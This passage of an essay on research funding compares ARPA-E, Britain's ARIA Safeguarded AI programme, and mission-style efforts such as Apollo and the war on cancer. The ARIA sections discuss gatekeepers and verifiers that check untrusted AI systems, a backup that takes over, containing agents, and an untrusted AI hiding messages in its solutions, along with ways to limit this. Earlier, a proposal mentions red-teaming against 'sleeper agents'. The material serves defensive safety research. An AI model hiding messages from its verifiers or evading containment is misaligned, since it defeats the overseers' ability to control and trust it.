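HACMS and XAI are only two programmes, and neither shows what would have happened under an ordinary funder. To learn whether the ARPA model itself helps, researchers need many projects and a comparison group. The US Department of Energy provides both. In 2007 Congress authorised an agency modelled on DARPA within the department, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which began funding projects in 2009.

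ARPA-E is the best-measured copy of DARPA for practical reasons. Other offices in the Department of Energy fund energy research in more conventional ways, which gives researchers thousands of awards to compare with ARPA-E's. Unlike DARPA, which uses no peer review, ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals, though its programme managers don't have to follow the scores. It also published a list of promising applicants it had turned down, and it let two researchers, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, analyse its internal records. Goldstein is an author of all the main statistical studies, so they aren't fully independent of each other.

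### Papers, patents and start-ups

Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018), in *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, tested whether ARPA-E awards combine discovery with invention. They examined nearly 4,000 awards that the Department of Energy made between 2010 and 2015 and checked which had led to a scientific paper, a patent or both. In the working version of the study, they reported that the odds of producing both were at least five times higher for ARPA-E awards than for similar awards from the department's other offices. ARPA-E awards produced more technology without producing less new science.

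The think tank ITIF (2018) summarised this as "five times more likely", which overstates it because the fivefold difference is in the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of ordinary awards produced both, their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Five times that is 1.25, which corresponds to a chance of 1.25 / 2.25, or about 56%, a little under three times the original 20%. The ratio of odds is close to the ratio of chances only when the outcome is rare.

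A paper and a patent from the same award are a rough sign of use-inspired basic research, but ARPA-E may have chosen teams that would have produced both anyway. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) tried to account for this in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*. They studied 1,287 American clean-technology companies that were at most five years old in 2010, including 25 that ARPA-E funded that year. They compared these 25 with start-ups that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, with start-ups funded by the Department of Energy's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), and with the rest. The comparisons controlled for each company's age, technology, and earlier patents and venture capital.

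| ARPA-E start-ups compared with | Patents after the award | Venture capital after the award |
|---|---|---|
| Similar start-ups | About twice the rate | No detectable difference |
| Encouraged but rejected applicants | Higher | Higher |
| Start-ups funded by EERE | Higher | No detectable difference |

When the companies were matched more closely, those funded by ARPA-E plausibly patented between 1.5 and 3.2 times as much as the others. Rejected applicants patented no more than other start-ups, so the advantage doesn't come from more inventive companies being more likely to apply. Companies with EERE funding didn't patent more either, so public money alone doesn't explain it. But ARPA-E's managers may be good at spotting companies that are about to invent something, or may push the companies they fund to file patents, which the agency celebrates. Only assigning funding at random could separate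 the effect of choosing good companies from the effect of helping them.

The business results are less certain. ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017) devotes a section to private investment in funded companies, treating it as evidence that the agency was working. Goldstein and colleagues found that 52% of the ARPA-E start-ups later raised venture capital, against 40% of other start-ups, but the gap was within the margin of error. With only 25 ARPA-E start-ups, the data are consistent with their raising anywhere from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much money as similar firms. The study also found no clear advantage in survival, or in the chance of being bought or listed on a stock exchange.

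Rejected applicants raised roughly a tenth as much venture capital as other start-ups, even after the adjustments. One possible explanation is that ARPA-E attracts companies with unusually risky or expensive plans, and that an award lets them catch up with ordinary companies. Another is that the managers turned down the weaker applicants. The study also leaves out any company that grew out of a university project after 2010, a large omission because ARPA-E funds so many universities.

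### How managers choose and change projects

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals to work out which projects ARPA-E would have funded if it had only ranked the proposals. Under a ranking by average score, 55% of the 165 finished projects would not have been funded.

Managers gave some weight to reviewers' scores. Each extra point on a five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, whereas it would have raised it by 47 if managers had followed the ranking. Among proposals with the same average score, managers favoured those that reviewers disagreed about, so a proposal with scores of 1, 3 and 5 had a better chance than one with three 3s. One very high score helped a proposal, and one very low score did it little harm. Managers were also more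 likely to fund a proposal that reviewers called "creative", after allowing for its score.

Projects that managers had chosen despite low average scores were about as likely as the others to produce papers, patent applications or commercial interest. This is encouraging for letting managers take risks, but the sample is small. On Goldstein and Kearney's figures, these projects could have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to produce a paper. The study also lacks outcomes for the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected, which ordinary peer review would have funded instead.

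ARPA-E's managers can also change a project after it starts. They meet each team at least quarterly and rate its progress green, yellow or red. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that managers had ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. Active management at ARPA-E therefore mostly means revising plans, and managers stop projects much less often than the ARPA model's reputation suggests. A project rated red had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating the next quarter, so ending every red project would have stopped some that were about to recover.

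*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E managers reacted more to bad results than to good ones. Projects whose time or budget they cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney take this as evidence that active management limits losses on a risky portfolio. That is plausible, but the cuts themselves could also reduce what a project produces.

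ARPA-E's managers leave after three years, and about 70% of the projects had at least one change of manager. The National Academies found no sign that these changes harmed the projects.

### Which fields suit the model

According to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019), the ARPA model suits a field when the research serves a practical mission and the technology is at an early stage, with a lot of room to improve. The existing system for turning ideas into technology must also be working badly, so that good ideas go unfunded or never reach the people who could use them.

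Energy storage met all three conditions in 2010, when ARPA-E launched a programme for electric-car batteries. The programme's target cost was $250 per kilowatt-hour, while a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. Several battery chemistries were still immature, and venture capitalists had largely abandoned clean technology after poor returns.

A manager has to turn the mission of alignment research into a target as definite as $250 per kilowatt-hour. They could do this for parts of the field, for example by asking for a lie detector with at most one false alarm in 100,000 honest answers, or a sandbox that a red team cannot escape. But nobody has a comparable numerical measure of whether a model's aims are what its developers intended.

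Alignment research partly meets the condition about early technology. Azoulay and colleagues describe this condition with an S-curve, where a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. They think the ARPA model suits the bottom of the curve, where a few good projects can show that a new approach is worth pursuing. Many alignment methods are young enough to fit. But a monitoring method can stop working when a new model reasons differently, whereas a battery that stores more energy this year will still do so next year. A manager who sees a method improve on today's models may therefore not be seeing progress along an S-curve.

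Alignment research meets the third condition only in part. AI companies already pay for work that makes their products more reliable, so an ARPA-style agency would add little there. They have much less reason to pay for tests that might delay their releases, or for methods that mainly help competitors. ARPA-E calls such gaps "white space", and a public funder could fill some of them. However, if researchers also lack access to the models, a grant alone will not be enough.

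### Copies without DARPA's advantages

An ARPA-style agency needs the right powers as well as a suitable field. Azoulay and colleagues regard flexible administration and managers' authority over programmes and projects as the core of the model. The Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, which Congress created in 2002, was named after DARPA but lacked much of this authority. The law authorised $500 million for its first year, but the agency never controlled its own money as DARPA did. Other officials in the Department of Homeland Security largely decided what research the department needed, and the agency ran competitions and contracts to carry out their plans. Its managers therefore had little chance to back an idea that nobody else in the department had asked for. The department was also new and under pressure to deliver equipment quickly, so the agency's troubles were not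 all due to its design.

AI Forge has a similar weakness, because its manager has little say over topics or projects.

ARPA-E's managers have real authority, but the agency lacks some of DARPA's other advantages. At the time of the National Academies' review, it had about $280 million a year and 15 managers, compared with DARPA's $3 billion and nearly 100. The White House had also proposed abolishing it, so ARPA-E set aside the full cost of each project at the start in case Congress gave it nothing the following year. This protected the projects but made it hard to support a family of related technologies for decades, which DARPA can do. DARPA also belongs to a department that buys the kind of equipment it develops, while the companies ARPA-E funds have to sell to utilities, car makers and the public.

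Alignment research has a few obvious customers, the leading AI companies, so a successful method should be easier to get adopted than a new battery was. But unlike a defence department, which can specify what goes into its own aircraft, a funder cannot order those companies to use the method.

### What patents and papers miss

According to AAU (2026), an association of American research universities, ARPA-E has given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, which have led to 1,240 patents and 173 companies. The association's members receive some of this money, and the totals include no comparison group. The statistical studies do have comparison groups but cover only the early years. Goldstein and colleagues counted patents filed up to 2014 and venture capital raised up to 2017. Goldstein told Federal News Network that they had to stop several years short because results take so long to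 appear.

ARPA-E aims to change how the United States produces and uses energy, and early patent counts can't show whether it will. The National Academies noted that earlier technologies, such as the gallium nitride used in modern lighting, took several decades to have their full effect.

Patents are an even worse measure for safety work. A patent on a better battery can attract an investor, but a safety method does the most good when every developer can use it, and a patent could prevent that. Papers are easier to count, but a researcher can publish many that no developer uses. A better measure would be whether a company changed a training run, a monitoring system or a release because of the research, which is close to the test Orgad and colleagues propose for interpretability. Companies make such decisions every few months, so a safety funder could get this evidence much sooner than ARPA-E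 can learn whether it has changed the electricity grid. The funder would still not know whether the method will work on much more capable systems.

A new funder could copy ARPA-E's record-keeping at little cost. It could collect outside scores even if managers are free to ignore them, track the best rejected applicants, and ask companies about their plans before they see each result. When two proposals seem equally good, it could choose between them at random. After a few years, it could make the comparison that Goldstein and colleagues could not.

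### Proposals to fund AI safety this way

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues for more public money in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, its 2025 collection of project proposals, because companies have too little incentive to prevent harms that fall mostly on the public. It estimates that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment makes up about 2% of AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. One essay in the collection, by Evan Miyazono, proposes a large programme led by the US Department of Defense in which some teams attack AI models and others defend them, partly to prevent "sleeper agents". HACMS used its red team in a similar way.

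IFP also wants science agencies to use more flexible contracts and to fund whole research organisations, because AI research needs computing power and engineers that most universities lack. The National Science Foundation has started to move in this direction. FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* describes the foundation's X-Labs initiative, which offers up to $1.5 billion for team research organised around milestones, though it isn't specifically for AI safety.

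The main objection to an ARPA-style agency for alignment is that the most capable models, and many of the people who understand them best, are inside a few companies. The networking that DARPA's managers rely on is much harder when the relevant results are trade secrets. Recruitment would also be difficult, because ARPA-E's managers already give up salary and career progress to serve a three-year term, and an AI researcher at a leading company would usually give up far more. A manager who hoped to return to that company might hesitate to fund work that embarrassed it.

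HACMS, which moved its tools from an open-source quadcopter to Boeing's helicopter, suggests a partial answer. An alignment programme could similarly start with open-weight models, then have company staff repeat the successful experiments on their newest systems. This would suit monitoring tools and general interpretability methods better than research on dangerous behaviour that appears only in the most capable models.

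The arrangement would depend on the companies' cooperation. Boeing had a strong reason to cooperate with a defence agency, because the armed forces buy its aircraft, but the government is only one of an AI company's many customers. Before making the first award, a manager should therefore get a written commitment that covers which models the company will test, how soon, and whether outsiders may publish the results. If no company will agree, the programme should stick to questions that researchers can answer with public models.

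## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its change of plan

Britain already funds AI safety research through an agency built on the ARPA model, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a plan to provide mathematical guarantees for powerful AI systems. Less than two years later, ARIA cancelled a central part of that plan because AI was improving faster than expected.

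### The 2024 plan

The first programme director was David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, began with a weakness in how companies test their models. Testers can ask only a limited set of questions, so a user may still get an unsafe answer by asking in a way the testers didn't try. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible set of starting conditions:

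for every plausible starting condition C: P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

One of his examples was an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. The plan for such a system has four steps.

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about. People review every change to the model, as programmers review changes to code.
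2. They add a safety specification, which defines what must not happen and how small its probability must be. In Dalrymple's example, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. Developers train an AI system to run the grid, and another AI system searches for a proof that it meets the specification in every condition the model allows.
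4. A simple program checks the proof. The AI system runs the grid only if the proof is valid.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. People have to trust the specification and the model of the grid, but not the AI that finds the proof.

It may be impossible to prove that a system will stay safe for years, so one version of the gatekeeper checks each action separately. Before the AI acts, the gatekeeper must establish that a simpler backup system could return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the gatekeeper can't establish this in time, the backup takes over.

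*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of approaches with the same three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier may produce a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power. The paper compares AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory helped engineers reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. However, the load on a bridge is much easier to model than what people will do with an AI's advice, so the comparison mostly supports using the approach for physical systems.

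ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas, and Dalrymple meant each to answer a common objection.

| Technical area | Planned work | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Languages and software for writing models and specifications and checking proofs | Nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world |
| Machine learning | AI that helps experts write models, searches for proofs and trains systems that are easy to verify | A provably safe AI system could not compete economically |
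| Applications | Real organisations using the results | Businesses would choose ordinary AI instead |

ARIA planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. The organisation would have kept much of its research private, because the same methods could help people misuse AI. For the theory, ARIA funded 22 projects, whose researchers are to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages. In early 2025 ARIA offered £14.2 million to teams of software developers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants. Nine teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Dalrymple had originally scheduled applications last, but he moved them forward after public feedback so that potential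 users could influence the tools.

He wanted the programme to end by demonstrating an AI system that performed better than existing operations in at least one field and coped better with disruption. Full deployment in that field had to be worth billions of pounds. An evaluator could check most of these criteria.

Dalrymple's larger aim was harder to test. He hoped such a demonstration would help persuade rival countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards until society could defend itself against dangerous AI. A later edition of his *Safeguarded AI* illustrates this with a simplified game-theoretic model in which decision-makers think this path would take 30 years of research and deliver 3% of the value of unrestricted AI. If a successful programme changed those beliefs to 13 years and 6%, cooperating could become rational for each of them, though they would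 still have to be willing to hold back for more than a decade.

### Cancelling the machine-learning work

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, showed the same. He had wanted a dedicated team to give AI the skills that the gatekeeper needed, but he now expected many of those skills to appear soon without ARIA's help.

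ARIA had already offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million award. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, and quickly agreed. They called ARIA's chief executive, who also agreed.

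ARIA published the decision on 28 November 2025, and then reconsidered the applications work too. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that ARIA had planned a second phase of projects on physical systems such as electricity grids, to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than general access through a chatbot. The plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that this was now false. It dropped the second phase, let existing projects finish and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director.

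### The 2026 plan

In May 2026 Ammann published a second thesis under the same title. The programme now has two areas, tooling and applications, and will finish at the end of 2027. The £18 million has gone to tooling. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely", so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

Ammann argues that the new tools are needed because AI agents now write software far faster than people can check it. She wants large groups of agents to write proofs in parallel while a small human team checks the specifications and assumptions. Existing proof software stores its work as text files for human authors. Ammann envisages something more like a database, which could reject any new entry that lacked a valid proof.

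The first application is cybersecurity. In its call for proposals, ARIA offered £20 million for "blue teams" to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and for one independent red team to attack that software. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build, one to attack, and one to study the results and choose the next target. The red team can see everything the blue teams do, much as in HACMS.

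ARIA expects AI to make this affordable. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, ordinary language models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. The benchmark supplied the specifications, but engineers working on a real system have to write their own. Ammann concedes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications right "remains genuinely hard".

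By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still accepting proposals and reviews them in quarterly batches. Teams that started on schedule on 1 September have time for about eight cycles before their funding ends in November 2027, and could have finished only one by early December 2026. ARIA has not yet published any red-team results on the programme page.

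The page does describe one of the earlier applications projects. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified where guaranteed AI could help. The team is now working with companies to build and test a system. This groundwork is useful but a long way from the demonstration Dalrymple described in 2024.

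### Whether the guarantees are worth having

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, made three objections to these approaches in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof about a world model shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world. AI that writes verified software would be welcome, but it wouldn't replace work on AI safety.

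Steve Omohundro, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered the objection about size in an online discussion. He agreed that proofs about large networks are impractical, but said that a gatekeeper checks only what the network proposes to do. He and Max Tegmark had earlier suggested that machines for making DNA should require a proof that each sequence is safe. Hatfield-Dodds thought such proofs would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant something simpler, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the proof would show only that the machine couldn't make any others. That proof is feasible because people would already have made the difficult judgement about which sequences are safe.

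Ammann defended the world models in early 2025, before she became director. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Similarly, she suggests that biologists could assess a virus without simulating a whole human body, by checking whether any of its proteins would let it enter a human cell. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies. If the biologists missed a way for viruses to enter cells, a proof based on their model would be valid but the virus could still be dangerous.

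Ammann would therefore also monitor the system in use and switch to a backup if the world stopped matching the model. A critic replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. The critic overstates the point, since engineers can use a proof's stated assumptions to identify exactly what to monitor. But "guaranteed safe" is still a misleading name for a system that is safe only if its assumptions hold.

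An untrusted AI might also hide messages in its solutions. To limit this, Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which would convey at most one bit of information. But some problems, such as scheduling an electricity grid, have many acceptable solutions. For these, she would settle for limiting how much choice the AI has.

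The critics' best point is about scope. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open as natural language. It works best in well-understood fields such as electricity grids. The same critic complained that supporters use these fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but use much more general AI to argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together cover a lot of valuable work, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage any hostile person or AI could do.

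The critic also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A supporter answered that the framework was less than a year old and that nobody had promised major projects so soon. That was a fair reply at the time, but ARIA has since cancelled the phase most likely to produce such a demonstration for a physical system, so the critic's request still stands.

### What ARIA gained and gave up

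The change of plan can look like good management. After little more than a conversation and a call, ARIA avoided making an £18 million award that its own director no longer thought worthwhile. ARPA-E's managers, by contrast, rarely ended a project early. Some of Dalrymple's forecast has also come true. According to Ammann, a team working on the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proofs, to translate the widely used compression library zlib. The team then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

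However, besides finding proofs, the winning organisation would have developed ways to train AI systems that are easy to verify. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their models' coding and mathematics, but much less reason to make their networks easier to verify. ARIA may therefore have cancelled some research that nobody else will do. The decision did not reduce the programme's budget, because ARIA moved the money to tooling, and it is too early to know whether that was a better use of it.

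A less favourable view is that ARIA replaced its original goal with an easier one. In 2024 it set out to show that people could use very powerful AI under a guarantee, and hoped this would become the normal way to use it. Now it mainly wants to make software secure. A commenter on Ammann's replies to critics had already argued that better software security would be great but "not really an AI safety agenda".

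This is partly unfair. Dalrymple's plan had always included defending society against dangerous AI, and Ammann was arguing that secure software was important months before the cancellation. Other people in the discussion pointed out that better security would make it harder for hostile states to steal powerful models. It would also help developers contain AI agents they don't trust, which is the aim of one of the new projects.

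But ARIA has largely given up trying to change how companies deploy their most capable models. Secure software can stop an AI system from breaking into a power station, but does very little about one that deceives its users or gives them harmful advice. Even within cybersecurity, ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of losses come from attacks that don't rely on methods such as tricking people or compromising suppliers. Ammann also says it is an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme now depends partly on other researchers' alignment work, whereas the gatekeeper was meant to let people use systems they couldn't trust.

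Cancelling the machine-learning award was probably right, given what Dalrymple expected. It is harder to show that the new programme serves the original goal. Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that success in any one of the three areas would make the programme valuable, so a director could abandon two areas and still report success. When the programme ends, ARIA could make its record easier to judge by reporting on all three objections it set out to answer, including those it stopped testing.

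### When AI progress overtakes a plan

AI progress made the machine-learning award less necessary, because companies were already developing many of the skills ARIA wanted. A funder can welcome that and spend the money on something else. ARIA could also move the money for the applications work, but that work had a more serious problem. Powerful models became widely available before anyone had built the safer alternative, so the risk ARIA had hoped to prevent arrived early.

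Any funder that pays researchers to improve AI's abilities faces the first of these problems. Suppose a team can make today's models four times better at some task in two years, but ordinary models double in ability at that task every eight months. By the end of the two years, ordinary models will be eight times better, and the team's work will be obsolete unless its method also improves the newer models.

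Before funding each part of a plan, a manager should therefore ask whether AI companies are likely to produce it anyway. They probably will if it is a general skill such as writing proofs. But even with better models, people will still have to decide how much risk of a blackout is acceptable and persuade grid operators to install verified components. This work can take a long time, so it makes sense to start it before the technology is ready.

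ARIA's eight-week cycles also respond to the problem by letting teams choose a harder target whenever the models improve. This suits software components that a team can build and verify in six weeks, but would not suit the underlying theory. When Ammann took over, ARIA left the tooling teams' contracts and objectives unchanged, so the programme now combines short cycles in cybersecurity with longer-term research on theory. The theorists still have only until the end of 2027 to produce something the other teams can use.

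## Missions with a deadline: the Moon landing and the war on cancer

ARIA could drop much of its plan after a short conversation, but a government that has promised the country a result by a certain date cannot change course so easily. That is partly why governments make such promises. The date helps keep money and attention on the goal after the initial enthusiasm fades.

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London who has advised the European Commission, is the best-known advocate of organising public research around such promises, or missions. *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (Mazzucato, 2018) places missions between broad challenges and single projects. Protecting the oceans is a challenge, and developing a better filter for plastic waste is a project. "A plastic-free ocean" could be a mission, because many projects could contribute to it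 and people could check whether it had succeeded.

She gives five criteria for a good mission.

1. It is bold, and it matters to a large part of society.
2. It has a specific, measurable target and a deadline.
3. It is ambitious but feasible, at least in theory, in the time allowed.
4. It needs several scientific disciplines, industries and kinds of organisation.
5. More than one technology could achieve it, and researchers can propose their own solutions.

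Mazzucato also wants funders to set intermediate milestones, release money as projects reach them, and end a mission if its goal is clearly out of reach. She would still count a mission that missed its goal as partly successful if it brought wide benefits elsewhere. This is a fair way to judge what the public got for its money, but it weakens her second criterion, because almost any large research programme produces something useful.

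### Apollo's goal, budget and starting point

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to earth" before the end of the decade. The public would be able to see on television whether the mission had succeeded.

The White House chose this goal partly because engineers already thought it was within reach. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, Kennedy had asked in April whether the country could beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and wanted a space programme "in which we could win". NASA could answer quickly because it had considered a crewed landing since 1959. Some of its engineers had also worked out why the United States might have a better chance of winning a race to a more distant goal. The Soviet Union had bigger rockets, so it would probably build a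 space station first, but neither country was close to landing people on the Moon.

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, when NASA received about 4.4% of the federal budget, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. The Planetary Society thinks this early funding helped Apollo meet its deadline, because space projects that cannot afford to solve their hardest problems early usually finish late and cost more. After six landings, NASA told Congress that Apollo had achieved its objectives and needed no more funding.

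Physicists already understood the principles that Apollo depended on. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) describes how aircraft engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, who knew nothing about orbits, taught themselves from a 1914 textbook. The textbook's equations were good enough for planning a route to the Moon.

NASA knew far less about how to carry out the journey. When Kennedy spoke, it had sent only one person into space, three weeks earlier, on a 15-minute flight that did not reach orbit. Robert Gilruth, who led the group responsible for crewed spacecraft, heard the speech over an aircraft radio and was "aghast".

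### How NASA chose a route to the Moon

The Planetary Society's *John Houbolt and the Lunar Orbit Rendezvous* lists three main options.

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ascent | One huge rocket sends a large spacecraft straight to the Moon's surface and back | The rocket would take too long to develop and cost too much |
| Earth-orbit rendezvous | Smaller rockets launch the parts of a large spacecraft, which join in orbit around the Earth | The large spacecraft would be hard to land |
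| Lunar-orbit rendezvous | A small lander goes down from a main ship that stays in orbit around the Moon, then rejoins it | If the two failed to meet, nobody could rescue the crew |

The third option saves weight because a rocket needs fuel for everything it lands and lifts off again. For a trip from lunar orbit to the surface and back,

mass at the start / mass at the end = e^(total change in speed / exhaust speed)

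Travelling between lunar orbit and the surface takes a change in speed of roughly 1.9 km/s each way. If the engine's exhaust leaves at 3 km/s, the ratio of starting mass to final mass is e^(3.8/3), or about 3.5, so every tonne that makes the round trip needs about 2.5 tonnes of fuel. On the Moon's surface, the crew would not need a heat shield or the fuel for returning to Earth. William Michael, an engineer at Langley, calculated in early 1960 that leaving such things in orbit could halve the weight of the whole mission.

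Michael was working in a small group that had started studying the Moon in 1959, when most of NASA expected to build a space station next. The group's leader had said he would rather study the Moon to Langley's associate director, who told him to go ahead.

NASA nearly wasted this work after Kennedy's speech. In June 1961 one NASA committee rejected lunar-orbit rendezvous, and the chairman of another refused to discuss it because his instructions covered only rendezvous in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, the Langley engineer who argued hardest for the idea, sat on the second committee. When he rehearsed a talk for a contractors' conference that July, a senior colleague praised it but told him to take out the "nonsense" about lunar orbit.

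The first proper comparison began in August, when a committee on large rockets had different parts of NASA study each option. The committee soon ruled out a fourth idea, a meeting of spacecraft on the Moon's surface, and the calculations suggested that direct ascent could not realistically meet Kennedy's deadline. But its final report recommended a mixture of the two remaining methods. In November Houbolt bypassed his own managers and wrote a nine-page letter to NASA's associate administrator, asking, "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" He feared he would lose his job over it, but the letter led headquarters to seriously consider the method he favoured.

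Gilruth's engineers in Houston came to support lunar-orbit rendezvous when they tried to design a large spacecraft that could land safely. They considered adding a porch or a glass bubble so that the astronauts could see the ground, but neither worked. A separate lander solved the problem. Wernher von Braun's rocket centre in Alabama had more to lose, since Earth-orbit rendezvous would have needed advanced versions of its rockets and a platform in orbit that many of its staff wanted for other purposes. But von Braun backed lunar-orbit rendezvous in June 1962, against the wishes of most of his staff. Hansen's main explanation is that von Braun knew NASA would miss the deadline unless it settled the question. NASA announced its choice on 11 July, less than 14 months after Kennedy's speech.

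Houbolt and Gilruth later disagreed about who deserved the credit. Gilruth said that NASA would have chosen the method without Houbolt's letter, while Hansen finds that most outsiders supported Houbolt. George Low, a senior manager, believed that Apollo would have failed with any other method, but this was never tested.

NASA could narrow its options quickly because engineers could estimate the weight, cost and development time of each before building anything. The deadline also helped by ruling out the giant rocket and forcing a decision. But the winning idea came from work that researchers had chosen for themselves two years earlier, rather than in response to the deadline, and the committees' narrow instructions almost excluded the idea.

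### The promise to cure cancer

Less than five months after the first Moon landing, a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post began, "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." According to Cook (2010), in *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer*, the campaigners argued that a country that could land people on the Moon should be able to cure a disease. They suggested 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence, as a target date.

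President Richard Nixon took up the comparison in January 1971 and asked for an extra $100 million for cancer research. That December he signed the National Cancer Act. The act greatly increased research funding, created a network of cancer centres and gave the National Cancer Institute (NCI) authority over national planning, according to Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push*. The NCI's budget roughly tripled, from about $230 million in 1971 to about $690 million in 1975. *40 Years After Moon Landing* (Wanjek, 2009) puts total spending on the war on cancer by 2009 at $200 billion.

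Many scientists had opposed the plan. Sol Spiegelman, a leading cancer researcher, compared it to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Others feared that cancer research would take money from other fields, and that the government would waste it on applied research before anyone understood the disease. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* says that neither fear came true. As a large cancer centre, Memorial Sloan Kettering is not a neutral judge, but the second fear was exaggerated, because a lot of the new money went to basic research. Spiegelman's objection was much stronger. Nobody in 1971 could explain how a normal cell becomes cancerous, so planners could not calculate which approach would work, whereas NASA's engineers had been able to do this for their routes.

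The goal was also badly defined. Cancer is a large group of diseases with different causes, and neither the advertisement nor the Act specified what share of these diseases doctors would have to cure, or in how many patients, to meet the goal.

### What happened to death rates

In the early 1970s, about 199 in every 100,000 Americans died of cancer each year, after adjusting for the ageing of the population. The rate kept rising until 1991, when it peaked at about 215. By the early 2020s it had fallen by about a third from that peak.

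In the mid-1980s the NCI adopted the goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000, which would have met Mazzucato's second criterion. The rate would have had to fall from about 208 per 100,000 in 1980 to 104. In 2000 it was about 199, a fall of roughly 4%. Setting a precise target made the failure obvious, but it didn't help anyone work out how to lower the death rate.

The research campaign was only partly responsible for the later decline. Much of it came from people giving up smoking, a trend that began in the 1960s and took decades to show up in lung cancer deaths. Earlier detection and better treatment also helped, and treatment had improved dramatically for a few cancers, such as childhood leukaemia, long before the overall rate fell. Oxford University Press' *Cancer is no moonshot* (2016) argues that public campaigns still concentrate on finding and treating cancer, even though doctors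 have known a lot about preventing it for more than fifty years. A mission that put more effort into reducing smoking might have saved lives sooner.

### The search for cancer viruses

The NCI ran one of its programmes much more like Apollo. In 1964 it had started looking for viruses that cause leukaemia in people, and it later extended the search to other cancers. It hoped to make vaccines against them. The programme's managers planned the research with flow charts that led through successive phases to the goal, a method they had adapted from the planning of large engineering systems. They paid for much of the research through contracts instead of ordinary grants.

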